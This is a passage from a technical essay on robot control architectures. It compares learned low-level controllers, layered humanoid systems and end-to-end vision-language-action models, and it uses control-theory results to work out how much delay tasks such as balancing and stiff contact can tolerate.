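Small learned controllers worked on real robots before any of these humanoid models existed. Hwangbo and colleagues (2019), in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, trained one for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. It had two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 units, and set target angles for the 12 joints 200 times a second. Each pass through the network took about 25 microseconds on a single processor thread. The motors were hard to simulate, so the team recorded a few minutes of real joint movement and used it to train a second network to imitate the motors in the simulator. After about four hours of training, the controller drove the real robot at 1.5 metres a second, 25 per cent faster than the robot's previous record.

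Training in simulation has since become a standard way to make legged robots walk. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), Miki and colleagues added measurements of the terrain ahead to the controller's inputs, and their ANYmal robot completed an hour-long Alpine hike in the time recommended for people.

Learned controllers have less time to react in drone racing. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) raced a drone called Swift against three champion pilots. Swift won 15 of the 25 races and flew the fastest lap. Its control network had two layers of 128 units and chose the total thrust and the turning rates 100 times a second. A conventional flight controller, with fixed feedback rules, converted these into motor commands. The network was fast enough to win but far from safe, since eight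 of Swift's ten defeats came from collisions with a gate or with the other drone.

Later racing drones flew without a conventional flight controller. In *End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight*, Ferede and colleagues (2023) trained a network to command the motors directly and compared it with one that had a hand-designed inner loop beneath it. The direct version was 1.39 seconds faster in simulation but only 0.17 seconds faster in real flight. In April 2025, a drone from Delft, the same university, beat human champions in a knockout race in Abu Dhabi. It also used a network that commanded the motors directly.

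The fastest of these controllers ran on a fusion experiment. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave and colleagues (2022) trained a network to shape and hold the plasma inside TCV, a magnetic fusion device in Lausanne. The network took in 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. Each update had a hard deadline because a vertically stretched plasma drifts towards the wall unless the coils keep pushing it back. The team kept the controlling network small enough to meet the deadline and used a larger one only during training, to evaluate the controller's performance.

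The single network did the work of several separately designed loops and held plasma in a range of configurations, including two separate plasmas at once. A conventional controller still started each plasma and handed control to the network at a set time. Tracey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, later improved shape accuracy by up to 65 per cent and cut the training time for new tasks to a third or less.

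| Machine | What the learned layer sets | Updates per second | What lies beneath |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal (2019) | joint angles | 200 | joint servos |
| TCV (2022) | coil voltages | 10,000 | coil power supplies |
| Swift (2023) | thrust and turning rates | 100 | conventional flight controller |
| GR00T N1.7 with SONIC (2026) | joint angles | 50 | joint servos |
| Helix 02 (2026) | actuator commands | 1,000 | not stated |

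These results are strong evidence that a learned controller can meet deadlines that a large model would miss. The case for removing every hand-designed layer is weaker, because ANYmal, Swift and the GR00T humanoid all kept one. The legged, drone and plasma controllers were also each trained for one machine and a narrow set of tasks. Unlike System 0 and SONIC, they did not have to carry out whatever commands a foundation model sent.

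### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure tested a newer model, Helix 2.5, in 30 rented homes around San Francisco Bay. The robots had trained on the three tasks elsewhere but not in these homes. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that they completed the whole task in 56 per cent of trials, against 9 per cent with a model trained without Index, Figure's dataset of human behaviour.

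*Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, gives the results by task, with 140 attempts at each. The robots made the bed in 94 attempts, folded all four towels and put them in a basket in 87, and cleared away all 13 to 15 toys in 56.

The Helix 2.5 experiment tested the effect of data, not of learned, layered control. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the two models had the same architecture, task data and training settings, and both started from random weights, but only one trained on Index before learning the tasks. That model succeeded 56 per cent of the time and the other 9 per cent. Both had whatever layers Helix 2.5 has, so the layers don't explain the difference.

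To test the layering, Figure would have to change the layers while keeping the data fixed. For example, it could run the old C++ beneath the new System 1, or train one network to do the work of both Systems 0 and 1. The comparison with Helix 02 does not isolate the effect of the layering either. Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate with half the task data, but the two also had different starting points, since Helix 02 began from an existing vision-language model.

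The trial also provides little evidence about safety. A run counted as a failure if time ran out or if a person had to step in for safety, and the 183 failures include both kinds. The difference matters a great deal for the authority claim, because a robot that runs out of time may leave a towel unfolded, while one that someone has to stop may have been about to hurt somebody. Tony Zhao, who heads the rival company Sunday Robotics, responded to the results by saying that useful work requires reliability as well as generalization.

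### What the old code could prove

People who want the fast layer to be verified object that nobody has proved anything about System 0. Figure writes that System 0 "ensures every motion is executed smoothly, safely, and stably", but its evidence is a description of the training and some video. System 0 has 10 million weights, so the short stability proof for a joint servo does not apply to it.

The usual reply is that the hand-written code had no proof either. Figure has not said how it checked its C++, but the length of the code makes a full proof very unlikely. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) reports a proof that the core of an operating system, 8,700 lines of C, meets its specification. That proof took about 20 person-years, and Figure's code was more than twelve times as long as the operating system's core. A proof that Figure's code kept the robot upright would also have needed an accurate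 mathematical description of feet, floors and loads. Control theorists have proofs for servos and reference governors, but these do not cover the many thousands of lines that decide when to stop walking and start reaching.

BMW's experience is consistent with this. In 2025, before System 0 existed, an earlier Figure robot spent ten months moving sheet-metal parts at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. BMW added safety barriers and partitions, according to its account, which Salvador summarises. Apparently the company did not want to rely on the robot's software alone to protect its workers. Such barriers would hardly be practical for a robot doing housework in a family home.

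The reply is fair, but hand-written code has other advantages. An engineer can often trace a fall to a particular line and correct it without touching the rest, whereas retraining a network to fix one fault can change its behaviour in unrelated situations. Even when there is no proof for the code as a whole, there can be proofs for small parts of it, such as a limit on torque. However, a network like System 0 performs nearly the same arithmetic on every cycle, so its computing time varies little, while a program that solves an optimisation problem on each cycle can take much longer in some situations than in others.

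Without a proof, an engineer has to rely on testing. If a robot runs for $n$ hours under representative conditions and has no dangerous failure, then with 95 per cent confidence

$$\text{failure rate} < \frac{3}{n}\ \text{per hour}$$

Suppose the goal is less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Showing that a network meets it takes 3 million hours without a failure. In simulation, 200,000 robots running at normal speed would finish the test in 15 hours. Figure says it has built more than 350 of its current model, the Figure 03, according to 极客公园. If 350 of them ran day and night, the same test would take nearly a year, and any change to the network in that time would weaken the evidence. Simulation is far faster, but its results apply only to conditions that the simulator reproduces accurately. The Delft drones lost most of their advantage when they moved from simulation to real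 flight.

The authority claim could still be right even if the old code had no proof, because the verified component doesn't have to be the balance controller. An engineer could keep System 0 and add a small, verified limit on speed or force between it and the motors. This works well for an arm bolted to a table, because the arm can usually stop where it is.

A humanoid in mid-step may fall on whoever is next to it if a safety limit blocks a sudden movement it needs to catch its balance, or if an emergency stop cuts its power. The Figure 03 weighs 61 kilograms (Fox, 2026, *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*). A verified layer with final authority over such a robot would need its own way to keep it upright or make it fall safely, and balance is the skill that led engineers to use learned controllers.

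## The case for one network from camera to motor command

A third group of researchers sees the boundaries between layers as the problem. The designer of a layered robot has to decide in advance what each layer passes to the next, which limits what the robot can later learn. These researchers would train one network to turn camera images and an instruction directly into motion, an approach called end-to-end learning. Physical Intelligence, the Toyota Research Institute and Google DeepMind have built the models that come closest to this approach.

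### What a fixed boundary costs

Suppose a vision program locates the cup from the earlier example and sends its position and size to a motion planner. A full cup and an empty one produce the same message, so the planner has to move both in the same way. In general, if a program $g$ condenses an observation $o$ into a message $m=g(o)$, and a controller $f$ computes the command $a=f(m)$, then

$$g(o_1)=g(o_2)\;\Rightarrow\; a_1=a_2$$

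An engineer can add the water level to the message only after noticing that it matters, and the next problem may be a wet handle or a soft paper cup. A network that receives the image itself can learn to carry full cups more slowly if the people who demonstrated the task did so.

A boundary can also prevent a robot from learning from its mistakes. Training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ in whatever direction reduces an error $L$. If the error shows up in the final command, the correction has to travel backwards through the controller to reach the vision network:

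$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial m}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial\theta}$$

The middle factor is how much the command changes when the message changes slightly. It is zero almost everywhere for a controller that picks from a list of grasps, because a slight change in the message usually leaves the choice the same. A dropped cup then provides no gradient for improving the vision network. Trial-and-error methods can train the network without this gradient, but they need many more attempts.

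The DiffGR00T experiment supports this part of the argument, but it still used a separate learned layer, the body controller, and errors passed back through it. The objection is therefore strongest against hand-written boundaries that errors cannot cross, and much weaker against layers in general.

*Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on its first VLA of that name, describes a partial test of how much an interface between model and motion hurts performance. A vision-language model first controlled a robot's arms by writing short programs, then by outputting the path of the hands directly after receiving ten demonstrations. The second method did better, mostly on delicate jobs such as folding a dress or passing an object from hand to hand, and a version of the model adapted for robotics succeeded 65 per cent of the time. Although the program-writing method had no demonstrations,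 which makes the comparison uneven, the Gemini team concluded that the intermediate steps between reasoning and motion limited dexterity, and it built a VLA to remove them.

Large models can be made faster, which weakens the common argument that their slowness justifies a layered design. Google DeepMind cut the response time of the large part of Gemini Robotics from seconds to under 160 milliseconds, and FlashVLA's calls take 20 milliseconds. An interface designed around a two-second model stays in the software and keeps discarding the same information even after the model becomes a hundred times faster. This is a good reply to the rate claim where the deadline is tens of milliseconds or longer, but it doesn't address the authority claim.

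### Physical Intelligence's π models

Physical Intelligence introduced its first general-purpose model, π0, in October 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). π0.5 followed in April 2025 and was meant to work in unfamiliar places. π\*0.6, which the company also trained on the robot's own experience, came in November 2025. The newest version with a published design is π0.7, from April 2026.

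π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a vision-language backbone of 4 billion, which started out as Google's Gemma 3 model, and an "action expert" of 860 million. The backbone takes in up to four camera views with several seconds of history, the robot's joint positions and the instruction. The action expert starts from 50 random actions and refines them in five passes, drawing each time on the backbone's internal activations. The robot executes the first 15 or 25 of these actions, which last 0.3 or 0.5 seconds at 50 a second, while the model computes the next chunk.

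The engineers simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training so that each new chunk would continue smoothly from the motion already under way. At the maximum delay, the average response to a sudden event would take 390 or 490 milliseconds by the reaction-time formula given earlier, depending on how many actions the robot executes per chunk.

The backbone and action expert resemble Figure's Systems 2 and 1, but much more information passes between them. System 1 gets only a list of numbers from System 2, often computed from an older image, whereas the action expert can use everything the backbone computed from the latest images.

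Ai and colleagues block the action expert's errors from flowing back into the backbone. They instead train the backbone to predict the same actions written as discrete symbols, which makes its training more stable. This leading example of a single network therefore lacks one of the main advantages claimed for the design, that errors can reach every part of the network.

π0.7 also has company when it runs. A second model with the same architecture breaks an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "open the fridge door". An image generator built from a 14-billion-parameter model can supply pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, with a new set at least every four seconds. Both work in the background, and π0.7 uses whatever they produced last. This is a layered control architecture. Physical Intelligence trained the layers, but its engineers chose words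 and pictures as the messages between them.

### Toyota's single horizon and Google's split model

The Toyota Research Institute's Large Behavior Models are closer to the pure idea. The TRI LBM Team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, used one diffusion network, which learns to turn random noise into a plausible motion. It begins with a set of random actions and repeatedly applies the rule

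$$A^{k-1}=\alpha\bigl(A^{k}-\gamma\,\epsilon_\theta(O,A^{k},k)\bigr)$$

where $A^k$ is the set of actions with $k$ cleaning steps still to go, $O$ stands for the camera images, hand positions and instruction, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise that remains. The factors $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ follow a fixed schedule.

The network outputs 16 time steps of 20 numbers each, giving the position, orientation and gripper opening of two robot hands. At ten steps a second, this covers 1.6 seconds. The robot executes the first eight steps, or 0.8 seconds, and then the network produces a new set. No slower model plans above it, so every decision, from which object to pick up to how to tilt the gripper, comes from the same network over the same span of time.

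Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) is a single VLA that runs on two computers. Its backbone, a compressed version of a larger reasoning model, runs in a data centre because a model of that size may not fit on a robot's own computer. A smaller decoder on the robot turns the backbone's output into action chunks, partly to compensate for the backbone's delay. The path from image to action chunk takes about 250 milliseconds, and the robot receives 50 commands a second. The model's successor, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), controlled two kinds of two-armed robot and the Apollo humanoid without separate training for each.

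Hosting a model remotely adds a delay that faster chips cannot remove. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* announced that outside developers could adapt the company's latest models and run them over the internet. Most early applications ran this way, and some had trouble with their network connections. Better engineering reduces latency, as advocates of end-to-end control expect, but developers can use the gain to run larger models or make hosting cheaper instead of making robots react faster.

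### What the robots managed to do

Google DeepMind first tested its 2025 model on 20 short tasks with no extra training, and the model succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on half of them. The team then trained specialised versions on six longer tasks, using 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations of each. It ran 20 trials per task for every model, or 12 for the spelling game, in which the robot spells the name of a pictured object with letter tiles. The table gives the percentage of successful trials.

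| Task | Gemini Robotics | Google's rebuild of π0 | Diffusion, many tasks | Diffusion, one task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoop nuts into a salad | 100 | 90 | 65 | 60 |
| Pack a lunch-box | 100 | 0 | 35 | 20 |
| Play cards | 90 | 15 | 65 | 85 |
| Spell a word | 83 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Move peas with tongs | 55 | 40 | 20 | 75 |
| Fold an origami fox | 45 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Packing the lunch-box required sliding bread into a narrow plastic bag and closing two zips, and making the origami fox required four precise folds. A network trained only on the pea task succeeded four more times in 20 trials than Gemini Robotics, but that difference is too small to prove much.

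The Toyota study was the most careful of these experiments. It included 1,800 trials on real robots, with 50 for each combination of task, model and conditions, and the people scoring them did not know which model was running. The team trained a network on about 1,700 hours of varied demonstrations, trained it further on one task, and compared it with an identical network trained only on that task. The single-task network never finished setting a breakfast table, while the broadly trained one sometimes did. With only 15 per cent of the breakfast demonstrations, the broadly trained network made significantly more progress than the single-task network did with all of them.

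Broad training also had odd side effects. On a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the adapted network succeeded in only a third of its runs, and in 89 of 200 runs the robot never left its starting position.

The main question about π0.7 was whether its skills carry over to new situations. Ai and colleagues had it fold shirts with two UR5e arms, heavy industrial machines for which the company had collected no laundry data. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for ten experienced operators making their first attempts by remote control, who had also folded shirts only with other robots. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time on familiar tasks, and 60 to 80 per cent of the time on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot.

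Cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer was harder. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task when given just the overall instruction, but did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then trained a separate model to give those instructions. The improvement came from giving π0.7 better instructions, as a supporter of layered control would have predicted.

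Google DeepMind moved on to whole humanoids in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a VLA that controls an Apollo 2 robot "from feet to fingertips", including a five-fingered hand with 22 independent movements. A separate reasoning model sits above the VLA and plans tasks lasting several minutes. The company reported that the robot, using its whole body, picked objects up from a shelf in 76.3 per cent of attempts, from a table in 68.4 per cent and from the floor in 45.7 per cent (reproduced in humanoid.guide, *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*).

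Results with the five-fingered hand varied far more.

| Task with the five-fingered hand | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Use a dustpan | 32% |

All five rates are multiples of four, which would fit 25 attempts at each task. If so, the true rate for screwing in a bulb could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 55 per cent, but the gap between screwing and unscrewing would still be far too large to be chance. eesel.ai's *Gemini Robotics 2* offers a sensible explanation. A bulb comes out even if the hand is slightly off, but to put one in, the hand must keep it in line with the socket while applying torque. The same article reports 89.6 per cent on precise insertion with a simple two-fingered gripper, so the difficulty seems to lie in coordinating many fingers under load. Google DeepMind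 acknowledged that such work "remains challenging". In November it released a successor, which Parada (2026) presents in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety.

These experiments show that a robot can fold paper, pack a lunch and fold laundry without a hand-written motion planner, which many engineers would have doubted a few years ago. But they leave open whether one network works better than several. Google DeepMind's baselines in the table were all networks that go from images to actions, and Toyota compared two copies of the same architecture. The tasks also tolerated delay. Paper, bread and shirts mostly stay where the robot leaves them, so responding half a second late usually does little harm.

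### The servo under the network

Nearly all of these models output only positions. π0.7 outputs joint angles or hand poses, and an ordinary joint servo drives the motors to reach them. If the output is a hand pose, a fixed calculation called inverse kinematics first finds joint angles that would place the hand there. On Toyota's robots, the inverse-kinematics layer also prevents collisions, and a controller below it makes each joint behave like a spring with a damper.

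A humanoid needs more than a servo beneath the large model. *CLIFT* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's on-device model running on a Unitree G1, a small humanoid. The model outputs joint angles for the arms and hands, plus a walking velocity and a heading, and a separate learned controller keeps the robot balanced and moves all the joints. The large model outputs 1.6 seconds of motion at a time and replans only when the robot has finished it. If someone bumps the robot early in those 1.6 seconds, the large model does not respond for well over a second, and the balance controller has to correct for the bump on its own.

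| Model and robot | What the model outputs | What runs beneath it |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 on two-armed robots | joint angles or hand poses, 20 or 50 a second | inverse kinematics for hand poses, then a joint servo |
| Large Behavior Model on two Franka arms | hand poses and gripper openings, 10 a second | inverse kinematics with collision avoidance, then a spring-like joint controller |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device on a Unitree G1 | arm and hand angles, walking velocity, heading | learned whole-body controller |

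A network that outputs positions can still control force indirectly. If the servo makes the hand behave like a spring of stiffness $K$, and the network places the target $x_d$ beyond a surface at $x_s$, the hand presses with a force of

$$F=K\,(x_d-x_s)$$

With a stiffness $K$ of 1,000 newtons per metre, a target 5 millimetres below a tabletop produces 5 newtons of force. If the table is 5 millimetres lower than the network's output assumed, the force is zero, and if it is 5 millimetres higher, the force doubles. The network can correct this only at its next observation. An engineer usually fixes $K$ in advance, so a hand-chosen boundary remains between the network and the motors. Advocates of end-to-end control object to this kind of boundary, and it could matter a good deal for a task like screwing in a bulb.

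"End to end" usually means from camera to target position. Some networks go further down the control stack, including those in the Delft racing drones, the Lausanne plasma controller, Figure's System 0 and the few torque policies that Zhang and Deng count. These networks are small, and none takes instructions in words. The large models that do take such instructions leave the last step to another controller, and no VLA described here sets the motor current.

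In practice, the large-model builders have conceded the rate claim at the servo level and part of the authority claim. Toyota left collision avoidance to a conventional controller, which can alter the network's commands. For the first on-device version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* recommended "safety-critical low-level controllers" matched to the hardware, and the company repeated the advice for the second.

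Gemini Robotics 2 also gives some authority to a large model. According to Parada, its reasoning model can detect that a person has come too close and bring the robot to a safe stop. The model could prevent some injuries, because a fixed safety program might miss a child half hidden behind a sofa. But Parada gives no response time for the stop, which affects how close the child could get before the arm halts.

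## How much delay a physical task tolerates

Whether a robot stops in time for a child depends on both the child's speed and the model's response time. Every control loop has a similar deadline, set by the physical process it controls, and these deadlines range from half a millisecond to several seconds. Things that fall and contact with stiff surfaces set the shortest deadlines, and control theory has a formula for each.

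### Things that fall

A stick balanced on its end tips slowly at first and then faster, because its lean grows in proportion to $e^{pt}$. For an inverted pendulum of length $l$, the rate $p$ is $\sqrt{g/l}$, so a short pendulum falls faster than a long one. If the controller has a total delay $d$, a new disturbance grows by a factor of $e^{pd}$ before the controller responds.

Control theorists describe the resulting cost with the complementary sensitivity function, $T$. For each frequency, $T$ gives the size of the robot's movement in response to a measurement error that oscillates at that frequency. If its peak is 2, then at the worst frequency a one-centimetre wobble in the camera's estimate makes the robot wobble by two centimetres. A high peak also leaves less room for mistakes in the designer's model of the robot. With a peak of 2, an error of 50 per cent at the worst frequency can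 make the loop unstable. Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin (1997), in *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control*, give the general theorem from which a lower limit on the peak follows:

$$\max_\omega |T(j\omega)| \;\ge\; e^{pd}$$

Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, prove it in a few lines. They evaluate $T$ at $s=p$, which describes the response to a signal that grows like $e^{pt}$ instead of oscillating. A stick falls this way without any push, so its own response at $s=p$ is infinite, and any loop that keeps it upright must have $T(p)=1$. $T$ can be written as $T(s)=R(s)\,e^{-sd}$, where the exponential is the delay and $R$ is everything else. At $s=p$ the delay factor is $e^{-pd}$, which is less than 1, so $R(p)$ must equal $e^{pd}$. By the maximum modulus principle from complex analysis, $R$ must be at least this large at some ordinary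 frequency. Delay shifts an ordinary oscillation in time without changing its size, so $T$ is also at least $e^{pd}$ in size at that frequency.

The bound holds for every linear controller, including one that uses its own past commands to predict the fall. But a foundation model is not linear. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (2021) applies limits of this kind to controllers that work from camera images, and notes that they hold as stated only for linear systems with linear controllers.

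A simpler argument covers nonlinear controllers too. Suppose a humanoid's mass sits 1 metre above its ankles, and the robot can shift its support point up to 10 centimetres forward within its foot. With no delay, it can recover without stepping from a push that sets its body moving at 31 centimetres a second. During a delay of $d$ seconds, the effect of the push grows by a factor of $e^{pd}$, so the largest push it can recover from shrinks by the same factor. That limit falls to 16 centimetres a second with a delay of 0.22 seconds, and to 6.5 with a delay of half a second. No control rule, learned or hand-written, can recover the lost margin, because the length of the foot limits how far the support point can move.

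### Two pendulums

To keep the lower limit on the peak under 2, the total delay must satisfy

$$d \le \ln 2\,\sqrt{\frac{l}{g}}$$

This gives about 0.22 seconds for a length of 1 metre and 0.07 seconds for 0.1 metres. The table shows the smallest possible peak at several delays.

| Total delay | Pendulum of 1 m | Pendulum of 0.1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 70 ms | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 220 ms | 2.0 | 8.8 |
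| 500 ms | 4.8 | 142 |

The length here is that of an idealised pendulum with all its mass at the tip. The 1-metre case corresponds to a real stick of 1.5 metres. Weight matters much less than length. Leong and Doyle calculate that a 20-kilogram gym bar is hardly more difficult to balance than a light stick, although it is tiring to hold up.

Designers use a peak of 2 as a convention, and balance does not fail suddenly beyond it. People who balance a stick by eye have a delay of roughly 0.3 seconds, which puts the lower limit on the peak at about 2.6 for the longer pendulum, and they can still keep the stick up. In theory a linear controller can stabilize a pendulum at any delay, but the amplification grows exponentially with the delay until responding to ordinary measurement noise takes more force than the motors can produce. At a peak of 142, an error of one millimetre could become a movement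 of 14 centimetres.

Real machines tolerate less delay than the simple bound allows, because motors can't follow very rapid corrections. Seron and colleagues give a stricter bound that accounts for this limit. If the response has to stay below one half at all frequencies above 2.5 cycles a second, their formula reduces the tolerable delay for the 1-metre pendulum from 0.22 to about 0.17 seconds.

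Stein (2003) observes in *Respect the Unstable* that most of the dangerous applications of automatic control involve systems that diverge too fast for a person to control by hand. A large model with a reaction time close to a person's would also be too slow to control them.

### Adding up the delay

The $d$ in these formulas covers the entire loop, from the physical event to the motor's response:

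$$d = d_{\text{sensing}} + d_{\text{computing}} + d_{\text{transmission}} + \tfrac12\,T_{\text{hold}}$$

The last term is the average wait from the earlier reaction-time formula. $T_{\text{hold}}$ is the time until commands based on a newer observation take over. For a model that outputs action chunks, this is the time the robot spends executing each chunk.

A faster model reduces only part of this delay. In the set-up that *Toward Real-Time VLAs* measured, everything except the model's computation took about 65 milliseconds. Holding each command until the next picture from a camera running at 30 frames a second would add 17 more on average. The total would be 82 milliseconds even if the model took no time, and the 0.1-metre pendulum allows only 70. That robot would need faster sensors and motors as well as a faster model.

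What the sensor measures also matters. Leong and Doyle show that a stick becomes far harder to balance when the person can see only a low point on it, because some swings of the stick leave that point almost still. In their formula, observing a 1-metre pendulum only at its midpoint multiplies the smallest possible sensitivity peak by 5.8, as much as an extra 0.56 seconds of delay would. Seron and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a controller has to infer a pendulum's angle from the position of the cart beneath it. The sensitivity peak is then at least 100, and they recommend measuring the angle directly instead of trying to improve the algorithm. For a robot with a badly placed camera, a second camera or a gyroscope could therefore help more than a faster processor.

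### Stiff contact

A robot that must keep itself from falling can tolerate a delay of tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Contact can require much shorter delays, as engineers found when they built haptic devices, which are motorised handles that let a person feel virtual objects. To imitate a wall, a computer measures how far the handle has moved into it, multiplies that distance by a stiffness $K$, and pushes back with the resulting force until the next measurement. The time between measurements is the sample time $T$ (unrelated to the sensitivity function). If the wall is too stiff for the sample time, the handle buzzes against it.

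The buzzing happens because the force is always slightly out of date. On the way in, the computer uses an earlier, shallower position and pushes back too weakly. On the way out it uses a deeper position and pushes too hard. The wall therefore returns more energy than the hand put into it. The measurement is on average $T/2$ old, so at speed $v$ the force is wrong by about $KTv/2$, always in the direction of motion. This acts like negative friction, and the device needs enough real friction to cancel it:

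$$b > \frac{KT}{2}$$

where $b$ is the device's physical damping. Colgate and Schenkel derived this condition in 1997, and Roberts, Moore and Colgate, in *A New Expression for the Passivity Bound* (2024), repaired a gap in the proof. The condition guarantees that the device is passive, meaning that it never gives out more energy than it has received. A passive device remains stable in contact with anything else that is passive.

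Roberts and colleagues also include a further delay $d$ between measurement and force. When that delay is a whole number of samples, the largest permitted stiffness is

$$K < \frac{b}{T/2 + d}$$

The table applies this to a device with damping of 5 newton-seconds per metre. The last column shows how far the device would sink into the wall under a push of 10 newtons.

| Sample time | Further delay | Largest stiffness | Depth at 10 N |
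|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | none | 10,000 N/m | 1 mm |
| 1 ms | 1 ms | 3,300 N/m | 3 mm |
| 20 ms | none | 500 N/m | 2 cm |
| 20 ms | 100 ms | 45 N/m | 22 cm |

The stiffness in the first row feels like a firm surface, and the stiffness in the last row feels like a weak spring. A robot whose joints imitate springs in software faces the same limit. If a large model computed the spring forces with the timing in the last row, the arm would sag by 11 centimetres when it picked up a half-kilogram object.

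Damping computed in software is a poor substitute for real friction. Roberts and colleagues find that when speed is estimated the usual way, from the difference between successive positions, virtual damping $B$ makes the condition stricter, $b > KT/2 + B$, because the speed estimate is also late. Virtual damping appears to help with another common speed formula, but the guarantee fails with any further delay shorter than one sample.

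*Stability Boundary for Haptic Rendering* (Hulin, Preusche and Hirzinger) shows that the condition is conservative, since it excludes some stable settings. *Passivity and Stability Boundaries for Haptic Systems with Time Delay* (Hulin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2014) attributes the gap to the limited stiffness of human arms, because the condition also allows for contact with things far stiffer than any arm. A robot may well touch something that stiff, such as a steel bench, so a conservative condition is more reasonable in a factory than in a haptics laboratory.

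The looser stability limit falls steeply with delay too. Hulin (2017) calculates in *A Practically Linear Relation between Time Delay and the Optimal Settling Time* that one sample of delay cuts the largest stable stiffness to about a fifth, and eight samples cut it to about a hundredth. Even with the best settings, the device takes roughly five times the sum of the delay and the sample time to settle. Hulin found the same pattern on a single joint of a DLR/KUKA robot arm. By this rule, a contact loop with half a second of delay would take at least two and a half seconds to settle.

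### Tasks that can wait

When nothing is falling and contact is light, $p$ is zero and the exponential bound disappears. Take the earlier example of a robot hand approaching a mark, but give the outer loop a pure delay:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k\,x(t-d)$$

The loop is stable as long as the gain times the delay, $kd$, is below $\pi/2$, and the hand does not overshoot if $kd$ is at most $1/e$, or about 0.37. With half a second of delay, the largest gain without overshoot is 0.74 per second. If someone nudges the mark, the hand then removes over 90 per cent of the error within two and a half seconds. That is too slow for catching a ball but fast enough for putting a mug on a shelf. If the delay doubled and the gain were halved to avoid overshoot, the correction would take twice as long, but the arm would still be stable.

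The next table orders some tasks by the total delay they tolerate. The criteria differ, so the figures show the scale of each deadline rather than an exact ranking.

| Task | Criterion | Longest total delay |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate a 10,000 N/m spring with 5 N s/m of damping | passive contact | 0.5 ms |
| Imitate a 500 N/m spring with the same damping | passive contact | 10 ms |
| Balance a 0.1 m pendulum | peak can stay under 2 | 70 ms |
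| Keep the water in a sharply knocked cup | act within a quarter of a swing | 75 ms |
| Follow an object that wanders at 0.1 m/s | error under 1 cm | 100 ms |
| Balance a 1 m pendulum | peak can stay under 2 | 220 ms |
| Place an object on a still surface with a stable arm | most of an error gone in 2.5 s | 500 ms |

The rate claim is therefore true of some combinations of task and body and false of others. Current large models, with total delays from under a tenth of a second to more than half a second, are far too slow for the first two rows and fast enough for the last. For the rows in between, the answer depends on the model and will change as models get faster. The claim is much more secure for the first two rows, because cameras and motors alone take longer than those tasks allow.

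The delay a robot tolerates can depend more on its body than on the task. An arm bolted to a bench tolerates long delays when picking up a mug. A humanoid reaching for the same mug also has to stay upright, and if its centre of mass is 1 metre above its ankles, it falls like an inverted pendulum of that length. The same arms and model on a wide wheeled base would not have this balance constraint, at least at low speed.

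### Changing the deadline

Engineers can also lengthen a deadline by making the hardware softer. Suppose an arm moving at speed $v$ meets a surface, and the controller takes a time $d$ to respond. If the arm and the surface together have stiffness $K$, the force has by then reached

$$F = K\,v\,d$$

If a robot moving at 10 centimetres a second takes 100 milliseconds to react to contact, a contact stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre produces a force of 100 newtons, enough to break many objects. A springy wrist that lowers the stiffness to 500 newtons per metre reduces the force to 5 newtons. At the same speed, hardware that is twenty times softer therefore allows twenty times the delay for the same force.

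Zhang and Deng describe a wrist that uses this principle to put a peg in a hole. When the peg touches the hole's bevelled edge, elastic parts in the wrist let the contact forces guide the peg into line, without sensing or computation. They also describe actuators with a spring between the motor and the load. A physical spring responds without delay, but its stiffness is fixed when the robot is built, and a soft wrist bends under heavy loads.

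Software can also make an arm compliant, and it can change the stiffness during a task. In impedance control, the motors produce the same force as a chosen spring would. The arm must deliver a commanded force accurately, which gearbox friction prevents in most industrial arms. Admittance control suits those arms better. A force sensor at the wrist measures the contact, and the controller moves the position target away from it. Both methods need a fast loop because a software spring is subject to the stiffness limit above. A large model could still choose the stiffness a few times a second while the fast loop produces the force.

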